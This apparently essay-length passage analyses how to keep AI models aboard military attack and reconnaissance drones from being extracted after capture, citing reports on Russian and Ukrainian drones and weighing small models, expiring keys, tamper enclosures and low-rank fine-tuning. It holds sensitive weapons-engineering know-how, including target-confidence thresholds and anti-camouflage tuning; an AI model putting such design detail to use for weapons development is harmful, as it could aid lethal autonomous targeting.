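The lack of reports about weights is weak evidence that nobody has obtained them. *DIU has detected Nvidia Jetson in Russian "Monochrom" missile* explains that Ukrainian intelligence publicly identifies foreign components in Russian weapons partly to help its allies block their supply. That requires naming a processor's manufacturer but not reporting what was in its memory. Similarly, CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* traces the origins of 705 AI-related components from Russian unmanned systems, including memory chips, but this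 does not show what was stored on them. An intelligence service that had copied a model would also have good reason to keep quiet, as North Korea did about the Pueblo's cipher material.

Even without the weights, a list of target types would show defenders which objects to disguise. Tom's Hardware reports that the defences in Zaporizhzhia now include plastic sheeting set at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, but it does not say whether the captured code prompted this.

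The intact Molniyas also show that when a one-way attack drone fails to explode, the enemy can recover its computer undamaged. Erasure should therefore not depend on the warhead or the circuit that fires it, even if the drone's owner expects the explosion to destroy the computer.

Ukraine seems to protect its own drones better. CSIS lists encryption of onboard AI software among the ways Ukraine keeps its lead, because an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks but needs much longer to reproduce encrypted software. This is the clearest public evidence that a country at war encrypts such software. However, CSIS drew on interviews with officials and manufacturers, who have an interest in describing their protection as strong. It also says only that encryption slows copying, and does not claim that drones erase their keys when captured.

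### Putting less of value on the vehicle

Large numbers work against the owner of a drone fleet. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones. Suppose that 1 percent of such a fleet, or 100 drones, reach the enemy intact, and that each has a 99 percent chance of protecting its model. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one drone gives the model away is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

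Raising each drone's reliability to 99.9 percent cuts this to about 10 percent, but a design flaw shared by all the drones could still expose the model. Anyone planning a large fleet should therefore assume, as cipher machine designers did, that the enemy will eventually get what is on board.

| Measure | What it keeps from a captor | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small models for single tasks | Abilities the mission does not need | More models to train, test and update |
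| No training data or source code aboard | Material for adapting the model | Slower repairs and retraining in the field |
| Most capable models on servers | Those models' weights | Dependence on a link the enemy can jam |
| Expiring keys | A model that still starts long after capture | Exact timing or regular renewal |
| Tamper-responding enclosures | Easy access to the running hardware | Weight, heat, price and difficult repairs |

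#### Small models

Small models lose little performance if the task is narrow. The Institute for the Study of War notes that models for predictable, specific tasks need little processing power or memory. Avengers found that several specialized models analyzed drone footage much more accurately than one comprehensive model. Ukrainian companies also prefer small models because cheap chips can run them and engineers can retrain them quickly. Armed forces would have reason to use small models even if the enemy never captured a drone.

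The main drawback of small models is maintenance. A model built for one camera and altitude may do badly with another, so the owner needs more models and has to track which version is in each vehicle. A small model also protects only the capabilities left out of it, so if it recognizes tanks well, the captor gets a good tank detector.

#### Training data and source code

A model does not need its training images or source code to run, so they can be left at base without affecting the mission. Ukraine also withholds some of the data from manufacturers. Approved developers can train their models on selected images inside the defence ministry's protected system, without removing sensitive data from it.

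Retraining near the front is harder to reconcile with this rule. The Russian company Kronshtadt offers Mushtra-E, a system that retrains recognition models on images from the user's own aircraft, including in a version for tactical units in the field. A unit that retrains its models locally adapts faster and does not have to send its images elsewhere, but an enemy who overruns it could capture both the images and the training software. Drones that store video for later retraining carry a smaller risk of the same kind.

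Some data must be on board during flight. A drone that navigates by terrain images needs them when satellite signals fail, but they show a captor where the drone was going. The owner could load images of only a narrow strip along the planned route, but a drone blown outside it may get lost.

#### Models on servers

Running a model on a server is the only measure in the table that keeps its weights out of a captured vehicle altogether. It suits work that can wait, such as sorting reconnaissance video, but not the last stretch of an attack, where jamming is likely. CSIS reports that onboard navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, largely because the drones no longer need a steady link or a skilled pilot. An owner who moved the navigation model to a server would lose most of that gain.

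A force can instead divide the work between the attack drone and a ground station. In Russia's Lancet system, according to CSIS, a reconnaissance drone sends video to a ground station, which chooses the target and sends coordinates and selected images to the attack drone. The attack drone then needs to recognize only that target. This arrangement requires a working link before launch or before the final approach, and the force must still protect its people and ground equipment.

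#### Expiring keys and sealed enclosures

A one-way drone needs its key for only one flight, so the owner could load a key that the drone's chip erases an hour after launch, with no renewal by radio. This would disable a drone that landed intact without exploding. But a strong headwind might keep the drone in the air past the hour. A captor might also stop the clock that triggers the erasure, so the clock should be inside the same protected chip as the key, with its own small power supply.

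An enclosure that detects tampering can shorten the time a captor has with the running model. It also traps heat, which can force the processor to slow down, and it makes repairs risky because opening the case erases the key. An enclosure with an assumed price of $100 would add about 40 percent to the price of the cheapest Jetson Orin, which is $249. That might be worthwhile for a reusable reconnaissance aircraft with a valuable model. For a cheap one-way drone, the money may be better spent on removing whatever the mission does not need.

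### What is still secret in a public model

Ukrainian engineers build on openly available vision models, and Russian developers adapt public language models such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek. The secret parts are the fine-tuning (further training), the list of targets, and the thresholds that determine when the system acts.

If W₀ is the public weights and W is the captured ones, the captor can calculate W − W₀ and see exactly which numbers the owner changed. Adding these differences to the public weights reproduces everything the fine-tuning achieved, even though the differences are not self-explanatory.

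One common method keeps the secret part separate. The owner leaves W₀ alone and trains a small correction:

W = W₀ + BA

For a table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B might have 16 columns and A 16 rows. The table contains about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together contain 131,072, or 0.8 percent as many. If the same ratio held throughout a 4 GB model, the secret part would take up about 31 MB. At 500 MB a second, the vehicle could overwrite that in 0.06 seconds, compared with eight seconds for the whole model. The vehicle has to calculate the correction separately each time the model runs, which makes the model slightly slower. For small image detectors, the time saved hardly matters.

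Target lists and thresholds are more like cipher keys than weights are, because the owner can change them without retraining the model. Suppose a drone attacks when its model's confidence that an object is a tank is at least 80 percent, and the enemy learns from a captured drone that a certain camouflage net lowers that confidence to 75 percent. The owner can defeat the net by lowering the threshold to 70 percent across the fleet. But the drones will then also attack more objects that are not tanks, so the owner can change a threshold much less freely than a random key.
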